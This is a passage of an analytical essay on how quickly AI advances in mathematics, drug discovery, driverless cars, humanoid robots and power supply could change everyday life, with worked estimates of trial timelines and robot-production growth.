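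How much they learn from that work will depend on what the proofs contain. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found that OpenAI's October result on the zeta function used mostly familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine before. The Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance, he says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

Many mathematicians object to how AI companies behave. More than 8,000 people signed a statement that criticised OpenAI for rushing out the Navier–Stokes result without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. The Association for Human Mathematics asked colleagues to stop working with the company. But as early as April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported that some mathematicians were leaving universities for AI companies.

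In The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, the mathematician Hannah Fry wonders how a university could justify paying for a mathematics department if AI can advance the subject faster and more cheaply. Nestor Guillen of New York University replies that people will go on solving problems, as they go on dancing and writing poetry. Both could be right, since people can keep doing mathematics even if no one pays them for it, just as Altman's swimmers and hikers can keep swimming and hiking after losing their jobs.

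### More papers, slower progress

Other sciences have seen a large increase in output, which is easier to measure than progress. Hao and colleagues, in the study cited earlier, linked AI use to three times as many papers on a narrower range of topics. The scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive or better funded, so this does not mean that AI tripled anybody's output. The narrowing may occur because AI works best where data are plentiful, which draws scientists towards the same questions. In the ideas production function, that would lower λ, so extra effort would bring fewer extra discoveries.

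Kapoor and Narayanan have argued that science can produce more papers without progressing faster. The number of papers has grown enormously over the past century, but they don't see a comparable increase in the pace of discovery. If progress is limited by how fast scientists can read, check and build on new work, writing papers faster only adds to the backlog. AI could even slow science down if it added many unreliable papers.

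Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, Retraction Watch reports. About one in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited a source that does not exist, compared with one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. A computer can detect an invented reference, but it cannot tell from a paper whether the mice in an experiment recovered, so biomedical research has no filter comparable to Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs.

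Kirgis and colleagues, including Kapoor and Narayanan, tested more directly whether AI can do research without people. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers on AI, both unpublished so that the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The team repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

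Two case studies cannot settle the question, the judges had their own answers to compare with the agents' work, and both models are older than those behind the autumn's mathematics. The failures are still informative because AI research, like mathematics, is done on computers, so the lack of a laboratory cannot explain them. A better explanation is that no program could check whether the agents had run the right experiment or drawn a sensible conclusion. In mathematics, Lean can at least check their conclusions.

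### Why mathematics is the most favourable case

Mathematics suits AI because the research can run as fast as the computers do, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The results go mainly to other mathematicians, who use them to prove more theorems. AI can become superhuman in such a field early without most people noticing. Medicine differs in each respect. It faces the delays from experiments and trials that Amodei describes, and a successful treatment directly changes how long or how well patients live. Even the enzyme system that Anthropic says Claude helped discover needs laboratory work before it can be useful.

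For the same reasons, the lack of disruption after the Riemann proof is weak evidence that faster science in general would leave daily life unchanged. A human proof would have had just as little effect on households. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem the Clay Institute has officially recognised as solved, did not change people's working hours or medical care either.

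In Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, Bridson compares mathematics to the canary in the coal mine and expects AI to bring forward scientific breakthroughs that researchers had thought were decades away. He bases this on the systems' raw intellectual ability, which may well carry over to designing a drug or a battery. But the evidence from mathematics cannot show how much time that ability would save when the work also depends on experiments.

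## From biological discovery to treatment

Discoveries in biology usually reach households through drug development, which depends on experiments at every stage. The longest of these experiments take place in people. Rentosertib, a drug that AI helped find, has now gone far enough through testing to show where AI saves time and where it doesn't.

### One drug from target to patient

Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Existing drugs can slow the disease but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to design drugs, first needed a target, a molecule in the body whose activity a drug could change. It used one program to select a protein called TNIK and another to generate molecules that might block it.

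Insilico took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate, the molecule it chose to develop, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. In *AI Meets IPF*, the company puts the industry average for finding a candidate at 2.5 to 4 years. By the company's own figures, AI saved 1 to 2.5 years.

Researchers test a candidate drug in cells and animals before giving it to people. Phase I trials then test mainly for safety, and the first one for rentosertib included 78 healthy volunteers. In Phase II trials, researchers compare doses and look for early signs that the drug works. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports on 71 Chinese patients who took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main measure of lung function was how much air a patient could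 force out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

Those numbers are encouraging but tentative, because each group had only about 18 patients and the researchers designed the trial to test safety and tolerability. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists rare side effects, including liver damage. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, the investigators asked for longer trials with more patients from around the world.

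A phase III trial has to show that the drug works in a larger group. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a 320-patient trial that will compare the drug with a placebo over 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) calls the trial the first phase III trial of an innovative drug from generative AI. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects final approval three to four years after the start of phase III if things go well, which would be between late 2029 and late 2030, and only in China.

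After a drug is approved, an insurer or a public health service still has to agree to pay for it, which can take months or years depending on the country. A doctor then has to diagnose the disease, know about the drug and decide that it suits the patient.

### Where the years go

BIO, the trade association of the American biotechnology industry, found that a drug in phase I between 2011 and 2020 had a 7.9 percent chance of eventual approval, and that the successful ones took an average of 10.5 years. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* divides those years by stage. The time before trials is harder to estimate. In *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups*, the median company started phase I 5.1 years after its first financing, but the sample included only nine companies, and their times varied enormously.

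| Stage | Typical time | Drugs that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | 5.1 years | no comparable figure |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| All trials and review | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

Suppose AI made everything before phase I instantaneous. About 10.5 of the 15.6 years would remain.

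If it also halved the failure rate at every stage, 36 percent of drugs would fail in phase II, for example, instead of 71 percent. Of every 100 drugs entering trials, about 37 would reach patients instead of 8, nearly five times as many. But each successful drug would still take 10.5 years, because a lower failure rate doesn't shorten the trials.

Running phases II and III in parallel after phase I would shorten trials and review to 7.2 years. A six-month review would bring the total down to 6.4 years. Running all three phases at once would save another 2.3 years, but doctors would be giving a drug to hundreds or thousands of people before anyone knew a safe dose.

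| Change (each row includes those above it) | Years from first work to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 8 |
| Discovery and preclinical work take no time | 10.5 | 8 |
| Failure rates halve at every stage | 10.5 | 37 |
| Phases II and III run side by side | 7.2 | 37 |
| Review takes six months | 6.4 | 37 |

Fewer failures would make it easier for companies to afford running phase II and phase III trials in parallel. Companies normally wait for phase II results because phase III is expensive and 71 out of 100 drugs fail phase II. A company that didn't wait would waste 71 out of 100 phase III trials at today's failure rate, but only 36 if AI halved that rate. Better predictions could therefore save time indirectly, by making companies more willing to run both phases at once.

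Failures also use up time that researchers could spend on something better. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development?* finds that approved drugs took a median of nine years from first animal study to approval, while failed drugs took 11 years to fail. An AI that could identify the failures early would free patients, money and hospital staff for other trials.

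These calculations start when a company begins work, so they omit the period in which AI might save the most time. *Timelines of translational science* traces new kinds of medical technology from the start of research on them. The median technology took 29 years to reach its first clinical trial and 36 years to produce an approved drug, while the trials leading to approval took about eight years. If superhuman science could shorten the first 29 years to one or two, the delay between a new idea in biology and the first treatment would fall by about three quarters, even if trials took as long as they do now.

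### What intelligence could shorten

Choosing a better target is probably the most valuable thing AI could do for drug trials. A drug can block its target perfectly and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease. With a better target, the drug may also have a larger effect, which is much easier to detect. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the difference between the groups divided by the spread among patients (the standard deviation). A trial of a weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a trial of a drug four times as effective needs 25.

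Amodei makes a similar point in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work. The formula supports him on recruitment, which is a large part of the delay. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) names slow enrolment and the gaps between trials among the main brakes on development. (IQVIA is a company that runs clinical trials and sells data about them.)

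Choosing the right patients also helps. In *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*, cancer drugs developed for patients with particular biological features spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Patient selection may not explain all of that difference of almost three years, because the cancers these drugs treat may also have been better understood. Regulators took about six months to review either kind.

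Manufacturing can cause delays that have nothing to do with patients. The antibiotic oritavancin took 223 months, or more than 18 years, to get through clinical development, partly because its makers had to change the production process several times. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* lists this as the longest development time among medicines that the European regulator approved in a ten-year period. A capable AI might well have found a workable process sooner.

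Rentosertib's phase III trial gives an idea of how far all this could go. It needs 320 patients at 47 hospitals, or about seven per hospital. Even if every patient started on the same day, treatment would take 52 weeks. Xu expects three to four years, so perhaps two or three years go on finding patients, analysing results and waiting for the regulator. Better software and more hospitals could shorten each of these steps, but not the treatment itself.

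### What patients' bodies decide

Some questions take a long time to answer because the disease progresses slowly. A cancer trial may have to wait until enough patients relapse for researchers to compare the groups. Suppose it needs 300 relapses and one patient in ten relapses each year. With 1,000 patients, the trial lasts about 3.4 years. With 3,000 it lasts one year, so more funding and more volunteers can shorten a trial considerably. But the one-year trial can't show whether a drug prevents relapse or only postpones it to the second year, and finding out how patients are doing after five years takes at least five years, however many enroll.

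Researchers can sometimes measure a substitute for how long patients live or how well they feel. A scan may show a tumour shrinking within weeks, long before anyone knows whether the patient will live longer. American regulators grant accelerated approval on such evidence, and *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs approved this way finish clinical development about three years faster. Some later turn out not to help patients live longer or feel better.

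AI might find much better substitutes, and this is probably the best hope of shortening the wait. But researchers still have to show that a substitute predicts the outcome people care about, which they can sometimes do with records from old trials. A new kind of treatment has no such records, so researchers have to follow the first patients for years.

Research on ageing is the extreme case. Insilico reports that patients who took rentosertib scored as biologically younger on six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from measurements such as proteins in the blood. Researchers can get a clock's result within weeks, but no trial has established that lowering the score makes people live longer. Amodei forecasts a 150-year lifespan. Doctors could offer a treatment for ageing within a decade, but nobody would know for many decades whether it let people live to 150.

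### AI-designed drugs and AlphaFold

Rentosertib is only one drug, so industry-wide figures are better evidence. IQVIA (2026) reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small biotechnology companies got through phase I in the most recent three-year period. If their later success rates matched the averages above, about 11 percent would reach approval, compared with 8 percent for all drugs. The comparison is rough because the companies and years differ. Phase I also mostly shows whether a molecule is safe enough to continue, and AI that is good at chemistry should help with that. Far more drugs fail in phase II, where success depends on the biological idea being right.

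Trials as a whole have not become faster. Clinical development took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to IQVIA figures reported in Applied Clinical Trials (2026). This counts against the idea that AI tools have already sped up recruitment and paperwork across the industry. It is little evidence either way about AI in discovery, since a drug that finished ten years of trials in 2025 entered them in about 2015.

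Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. A protein's shape helps determine what it does and where a drug might attach to it. Working out a single shape in the laboratory could take months or years, but AlphaFold2 predicts most of them in minutes or hours. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists now routinely look up a protein's structure before planning an experiment. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

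AlphaFold doesn't predict whether blocking a protein will help a patient. It removed one slow step from a long process, and the later steps take as long as before. Pharmacies don't stock many AlphaFold drugs, but that is weak evidence that the tool has failed. A company that began work in November 2020 and took the median 5.1 years to reach phase I would have started trials at the end of 2025. At average speed, its drug would win approval in 2036.

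AlphaFold may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI will solve other problems in biology. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had collected over decades in a consistent format. No comparable collection exists for how a whole human body responds to a new molecule, and building one would take a great many experiments.

### Hands in the laboratory

Someone has to carry out those experiments, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices do so. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to have access to either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble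 building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to use the equipment or told them which materials to pick.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to mean anything, and with so few successes the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. There were signs of one in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded more often (69 percent, against 55 percent) and about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.75 to 2.6 times.

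The participants' experience helps explain why models that beat experts on written biology tests made so little difference. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because it shows people what to do with their hands.

The trial shows that knowledge on a screen isn't enough by itself to get laboratory work done. While this gap between knowledge and practice lasts, it also offers some protection against the misuse of biology. But the trial doesn't show that AI-directed laboratories would be slow. Newer models would probably do better at the sequences, and a trained technician taking instructions from an AI would have skills that these students lacked.

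Robots could close the gap, but they are not ready. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says no machine can yet do the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct, and he thinks such machines are not close.

### The enzyme system Anthropic announced

Elani was commenting on the best-known claim of superhuman biology so far. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reported the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for unusual versions of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and selected 20 for closer study. One agent noticed that a gene in some viruses that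 infect bacteria sat beside short, evenly spaced DNA repeats, an arrangement resembling CRISPR. Anthropic says an expert would have needed weeks or months for the search.

Human scientists did all the laboratory work, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports. They confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes.

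Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen disputed how new the finding was. He says his group had been studying the system for years and that its unpublished work describes essentially the same thing. He had also shared drafts and analyses with Claude through his private account, which The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) puts at the centre of the dispute. Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately and says he can't prove that it reached the model. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's term "autonomous" suggests. Anthropic says it did not train the model on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that it used his research.

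Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He considers AI excellent at searching for a needle in a haystack, which describes this result well. Even if Mestre is right about the overlap, 21 hours is remarkably fast for reaching a finding that a specialist group had been working on for years. But the slow part of the work still lay ahead. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

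CRISPR shows how long it can take to turn a biological discovery into a treatment. Amodei counts 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and the idea of using it to edit genes. Researchers turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and the first regulator approved a treatment based on it in late 2023, for sickle cell disease and a related blood disorder. AI might have saved most of the first 25 years, but it would have had much more trouble shortening the 11 years between the tool and the approved treatment.

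### Why COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

The pandemic provides the strongest evidence that testing can go faster. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the United Kingdom authorised the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine on 2 December. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that clinical development took eight months for this vaccine and for Janssen's, compared with a median of 7.3 years for medicines against infectious diseases.

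Very little of that speed came from faster thinking during 2020. Moderna, which made a similar vaccine, settled on a design within days of seeing the sequence. Nearly all the rest of the time was spent on testing and manufacturing, so a superhuman designer would have saved less than a week. A superhuman scientist could have helped a great deal with the earlier work on related viruses and RNA technology, which had taken many years.

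Testing of Covid-19 vaccines went quickly for reasons that don't apply to most diseases. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped their trials, and regulators read the data as they arrived. About 43,000 people joined the BioNTech/Pfizer trial, and infections were so common that 170 volunteers fell ill within months. Of these, 162 had received the placebo and only 8 the vaccine. Even with equally generous funding and an equally large effect, a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would take years to test, because researchers would have to wait for healthy volunteers to start losing their memory.

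Governments could repeat some of this without a pandemic, and regulators already have several ways to move faster. Demirci's *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* covers recent American approvals for rare diseases. Drugs with "breakthrough" or "fast track" status spent a median of 7.2 years in clinical development, a year less than those without. One cancer drug, adagrasib, took 2.9 years. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced vouchers that promise some companies a decision within one or two months. IQVIA reported in 2026 that regulators were also trying to reduce the burden on companies and to compete with one another on speed.

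Even an instant review would remove only 1.3 of the 10.5 years. Saving more time requires letting companies run fewer, smaller or overlapping trials, which means accepting more uncertainty about each drug. Regulators might accept that uncertainty more readily if AI predictions had a good record, but building that record will take several years of trials.

### What a patient would notice, and when

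Amodei told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that he expected "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, although he called the enzyme finding preliminary. His longer forecast, that a compressed century of five to ten years would cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, is hard to reconcile with the time drugs take to reach approval. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, that period would end between 2032 and 2037. A drug that entered trials on the first day would win approval in mid-2038 at today's average speed, or in 2034 with parallel trials and a short review. His forecast depends on the faster schedule for treatments against most cancers, and AI would have to discover many of those treatments early in the period.

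Altman reportedly said in November 2026 that he dislikes promises to cure cancer. His objection is to the rhetoric and doesn't contradict Amodei's numbers, but it fits the evidence on timing. *Breast cancer drugs* finds that successful breast cancer drugs take a median of 7.8 years from the application to start trials to American approval, compared with 6.9 years for other cancer drugs. A company that applied at the end of 2026 could expect approval in late 2033 or 2034, but only if its drug was one of the few to succeed.

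However fast the science moves, most patients would notice little change in their treatment for the next two or three years. The main exception is patients who join trials. Another is people who could benefit from a drug already on sale. If AI finds that an old drug helps with a different disease, doctors in many countries can prescribe it for that disease without waiting for new approval, although good doctors will want to see a trial and insurers may refuse to pay.

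People with pulmonary fibrosis in China may be able to get rentosertib around 2030, if it works. Drugs discovered by the systems of late 2026 could start to arrive in 2033 if companies and regulators change how they run trials, and around 2037 if they don't. There could then be several times as many new drugs each year, and treatments for diseases that have none today. A healthy 40-year-old might still notice no difference until a parent fell ill.

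## How fast vehicles, robots and power supply can be built

Once a drug is approved, a few factories can often make enough of it for every patient. Other inventions change daily life only after people build many large, expensive things, such as cars, robots and power stations. Driverless cars are the best-documented case, because American companies have to report their crashes and, in California, their rides.

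### Driverless cars, seventeen years on

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and turned it into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo took almost six more years to reach 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Growth has since sped up, and one expansion in October took about a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

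Waymo's driverless service is still small. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that it provided 1.53 million rides in California in September, its busiest month there. That is about 51,000 a day in a state of 39 million people, or one ride per resident every two years. Assuming each car makes 20 to 25 trips a day, 2,000 to 2,500 cars could provide them all.

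The safety record is much further ahead. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody over the same distance on similar streets, while its cars had about three. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent less common, and those that injured pedestrians were 93 percent less common. Rear-end collisions that caused injuries were only 48 percent less common, but the figures count crashes regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver can't always avoid being hit from behind.

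Waymo produced this comparison itself, but it used crash reports required by law, and Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. The human figures come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo adjusts the human injury count upwards, though not the count of serious injuries. Analysts cited by Quartz note that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. And 271 million miles, which Americans together drive in about 45 minutes, is too short a distance to compare deaths. At the American average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance.

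The main obstacle to driverless cars has changed over time. For the first eleven years it was the driving itself, even on wide, sunny suburban roads. Permits then mattered more. California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Two months later, a car from its rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the street. The state suspended Cruise's permit, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis the following year. Public acceptance can therefore depend on one bad crash, although plenty of people want the service. Compton reports that tens of thousands had signed up in the three cities that opened in September.

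Mapping and cost currently limit how far Waymo's service can spread. The company has to survey the roads in each new area, and its cars carry expensive sensors. According to Hubbard, nearly half the miles the cars drive in California are without a passenger, so fares have to cover almost twice the distance that passengers travel.

A superhuman engineer might have greatly shortened the first eleven years, and could probably make mapping and sensors cheaper. Replacing the cars would take longer. Americans own roughly 290 million vehicles and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all at that rate would take about 18 years. Shared robotaxis would reduce the number needed. Cars that already have suitable cameras and computers could become driverless through a software update, as Tesla has long promised, but regulators and insurers would have to accept the result.

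### What humanoid robots do in 2026

Robots already do a great deal of physical work, but most of them look nothing like people. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), an Epoch AI report, estimates that manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms in 2025 and 33 million wheeled robots, most of them vacuum cleaners. An arm on a car assembly line repeats a few movements in a fixed place, whereas a robot that could replace a cleaner or a builder would have to cope with clutter and a different task every hour. Humanoid robots attract so much investment because they could, in principle, use the same stairs, doors and tools as people.

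Humanoid robot shipments are rising fast from almost nothing. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of the year and expects over 50,000 for the full year. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites a rival count of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claims more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts differ by a factor of two, probably because the sources define a humanoid differently.

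The same sources disagree about how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research reports that more than 60 percent went into entertainment, research and producing training data, with 13 percent in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehouses. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses above 70 percent. These categories could overlap, since a shopping centre that rents a dancing robot is a commercial customer. IDC (2026), another market research firm, found over 85 percent of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours. On Counterpoint Research's figures, about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in six months, many of them to trial lines.

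Home robots are further behind. UBTECH, one of the largest Chinese makers, has launched a home brand that focuses on companionship, education and entertainment rather than housework. Some systems can fold laundry, but Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work.

Robots' limited skill is already a bigger problem than their price. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its full-size Optimus for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a worker costing $30 an hour and ran around the clock. A robot that worked one eight-hour shift a day at half a person's speed would take 250 days, which many employers would still accept. Employers aren't buying robots in large numbers because very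 few robots can yet do even that much work without supervision.

### How quickly factories could respond

Suppose better AI solved the problem of skill. Denain and Rivière ask how robot production would respond if demand exploded at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. A new plant takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in Western countries, though an American car factory can switch products in six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

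The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them, usually including six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no one else bought any. Chinese suppliers can expand production because reducers don't have to be made as precisely as computer chips.

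Wartime production suggests how fast manufacturing can grow. American fighter plane output grew 25 percent a year before the Second World War mobilisation and nearly tripled each year during it. Even with government funding, synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry. Denain and Rivière conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 10 million a year, with none going to factories or other countries, it would take 13 years to supply one to each of the about 130 million households in the United States.

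### Electricity and chips

Power stations are slower to build than robots. The newest American nuclear reactors, two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about ten years. Builders can put up a solar farm in a year or two, but it also needs a connection to the grid. The typical American power project completed in 2023 took about five years from connection request to first commercial output. Much of that time went on studies, queues and network upgrades, which involve many owners and public authorities.

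In *The AI industrial explosion part 2* (2026), Binder estimates how fast power supply could grow if none of this needed human labour. He starts with today's American economy, replaces all its workers with robots and AI, and calculates how quickly each industry could expand. To do this, he uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. For example, making steel takes ore, coal and electricity, and making a generator takes steel. In his model, machinery and metals double within months, because the economy can redirect so much towards them. Electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment per unit of output, so its first doubling takes four to five years, allowing for construction delays and some growth in consumption. The second takes roughly two more years.

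That calculation leaves out queues for permits and assumes a single planner who directs all investment, so it is a very optimistic estimate of what American institutions would do. It is a more cautious estimate of the physical limit, because it assumes no new technology. Even so, ordinary homes would use much the same grid for several years after machines can do every job.

Chips may be a tighter limit than Binder allows. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* objected that the most advanced chips depend on a very complex industry with long lead times, which extra money might not speed up. One gave memory chips as a good example of such a shortage. Binder replied that chips make up too little of an automated economy's equipment to be a tight limit, but he acknowledged that he hadn't studied them in detail and that the tables might obscure them by including them in a larger industry.

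The speed of the buildout depends partly on how much computing a robot worker needs. Under Binder's central estimate, one server with eight advanced chips could replace more than a hundred workers, but the plausible range behind that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand. If each robot needed a hundred times more computing than the central estimate, one server would replace about one worker, and the supply of chips would limit the speed of the whole buildout.

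### When robots build robots

Denain and Rivière's forecasts assume that people build and run the factories. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman instead imagines robots building more robots. He writes that people might have to make the first million humanoids "the old-fashioned way", but that those robots could then run the whole supply chain and build chip factories and data centres. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar develop the idea in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They expect AI to raise output first by directing human workers, and only later through factories that need no people.

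The results depend heavily on the doubling time. The table starts with one million robots, assumes that none wear out, and uses Binder's figure of about one kilowatt of electricity per working robot.

| Doubling time | Robots after 5 years | Robots after 10 years | Power they need after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 million | 1.02 billion | about 1,000 gigawatts |
| 2 years | 5.7 million | 32 million | 32 gigawatts |
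| 4 years | 2.4 million | 5.7 million | 6 gigawatts |

A billion robots would be one for every eight people, and running them continuously would take more than a quarter of the electricity the world generates today. With a doubling time of two years, there would be one robot for every 250 people, and they would add little to electricity demand.

The doubling time depends on how long the whole system takes to reproduce itself, including the mines, power stations and factories as well as the robots. Suppose the system is worth $100 billion and makes $70 billion of new equipment a year after replacing what wears out. It doubles in about 16 months if its owners reinvest everything, or 28 months if they reinvest half and sell the rest to households. A robot that could assemble another robot in a day would barely change these times, because the new robot would still need steel, electricity and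 somewhere to work.

Binder calculates a doubling time of about a year from the American tables. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lowers this to four to eight months by assuming cheaper buildings and production methods better suited to robots. Both estimates are for an economy that already consists mainly of heavy industry, and today's economy would take years to reach that point.

Several inputs don't double along with the robots:

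- Ore. Miners dig the richest deposits first. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so this slows growth very little.
- Energy. Growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the world's cheap oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants moves the doubling time closer to two years.
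- Land. Robots can't make more of it, and although there is plenty of empty land for factories, much less of it is near good grid connections or the people who would use the output.
- Permits. A planning office that approves ten power stations a year won't approve twenty because robots are ready to build them.

Binder thinks regulation would delay the build-out without stopping it, since a state or country that refused the factories would see its neighbours grow rich. This argument is persuasive for factories, which can be built elsewhere, but much less so for services that people use where they live. If Boston refuses to license driverless taxis, its residents can't use them to get around the city, even if Texas allows them.

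A reader who shared Forethought's podcast interview with Binder raises a more basic objection, that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the tables can rule out a shortage of iron as a reason for slow growth but can't show that robots will learn to do every job in a steelworks. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. But nearly everyone would have to move into the remaining tasks, and the need to retrain them is a problem that also limits the gains in the growth models.

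Another of Binder's readers asked who would buy all this output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Those who replied suggested that demand could come from arms races between countries and projects to remake the world. Neither has much to do with what households want, so an economy could double several times before most of the growth reached them.

### How long routines could stay familiar

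IDC and Smart Analytics Global both forecast shipments of about half a million humanoid robots a year by 2030, so the first million could exist by around then. If those robots are still no more useful than today's, the best guide to how they will spread is the driverless car, which took seventeen years to go from the first project to operating in 14 cities. At a similar pace, housework, construction and care would probably look familiar well into the 2040s.

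Warehouses and assembly lines could change in the early 2030s if capable robots arrive around the end of 2027 but people go on running the factories. Most households would not get a robot until about 2040, because employers would outbid them for the first several million.

If the first million robots start building others in 2030 and their number doubles every two years, there would be only 32 million by 2040. That is enough to transform several industries, but most people would still cook and clean for themselves. If the number doubles every year, there would be 32 million by 2035 and a billion by 2040, with seven eighths of the billion built in the last three years. Daily routines could therefore stay familiar for five to seven years after the first million robots and then change faster than at any time in history.

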